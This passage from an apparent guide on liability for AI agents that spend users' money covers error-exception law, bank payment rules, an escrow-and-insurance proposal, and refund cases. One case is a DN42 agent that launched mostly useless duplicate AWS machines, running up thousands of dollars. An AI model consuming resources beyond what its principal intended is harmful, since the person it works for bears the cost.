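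The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the act's exception for errors may let an individual avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct a mistake, and that a company can't remove this right in its terms of service. This gives companies that provide shopping agents a reason to ask for confirmation. However, the exception may not cover a mistake by the individual's own agent, because its wording concerns an individual's error in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Businesses can't rely on the exception.

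Businesses also have weaker protection at the bank. Goodwin explains that if a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by a payment order even if nobody authorised it. An agent with the company's banking credentials would normally pass the procedure.

The law is unsettled on whether the principal can recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. No statute covers this directly, so courts would look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every stated condition, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Written permission that specifies an amount, a purpose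 and any exclusions would leave less to argue about.

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a proposal for settling losses from agent failures without going to court. Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere suggest holding an agent's service fee until someone verifies the work, requiring providers to post collateral before their agents handle a user's money, and having an insurer cover failures in return for a premium. The insurer would need to know how often agents fail at each kind of task, and the researchers expect pricing that risk to be the main obstacle.

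For now, the principal's best hope of reducing a bill is often to ask the vendor. The DN42 operator reported that AWS had cut the $6,531.30 bill to $1,894, a reduction of 71%. Kelly cautions that both figures come from the operator, who had also asked the network's members for donations.

The Codex user did worse, at least at first. According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, OpenAI's support staff asked for invoices and request identifiers, then closed the case before the user could send them. They cited the terms of use and offered no compensation. Google refused a similar request. The user filed again with billing records and transcripts but could not reach anyone. After the user published the story, an OpenAI employee apologised in the thread and said a team was reviewing the case, so the refusal may not have been final.

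Two cases are too few to show that AWS is more generous than OpenAI, and their circumstances differed, since the Codex session produced work the user wanted while most of the DN42 agent's machines were useless duplicates. AWS considers requests for billing relief often enough that the University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* tells staff how to make one for a large, unexpected overrun. Google Cloud gave partial relief in a case that didn't involve an agent. Lyahn's *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend* describes a bill of £11,550 that the company reduced but did not cancel, calling its decision final.

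Because the vendor decides whether to give a refund, a principal shouldn't count on one when setting a threshold. If the DN42 reduction were typical, L would be 0.29 and the $40 threshold could rise to about $138. Based on the Codex user's experience, L is 1 and the threshold stays at $40.
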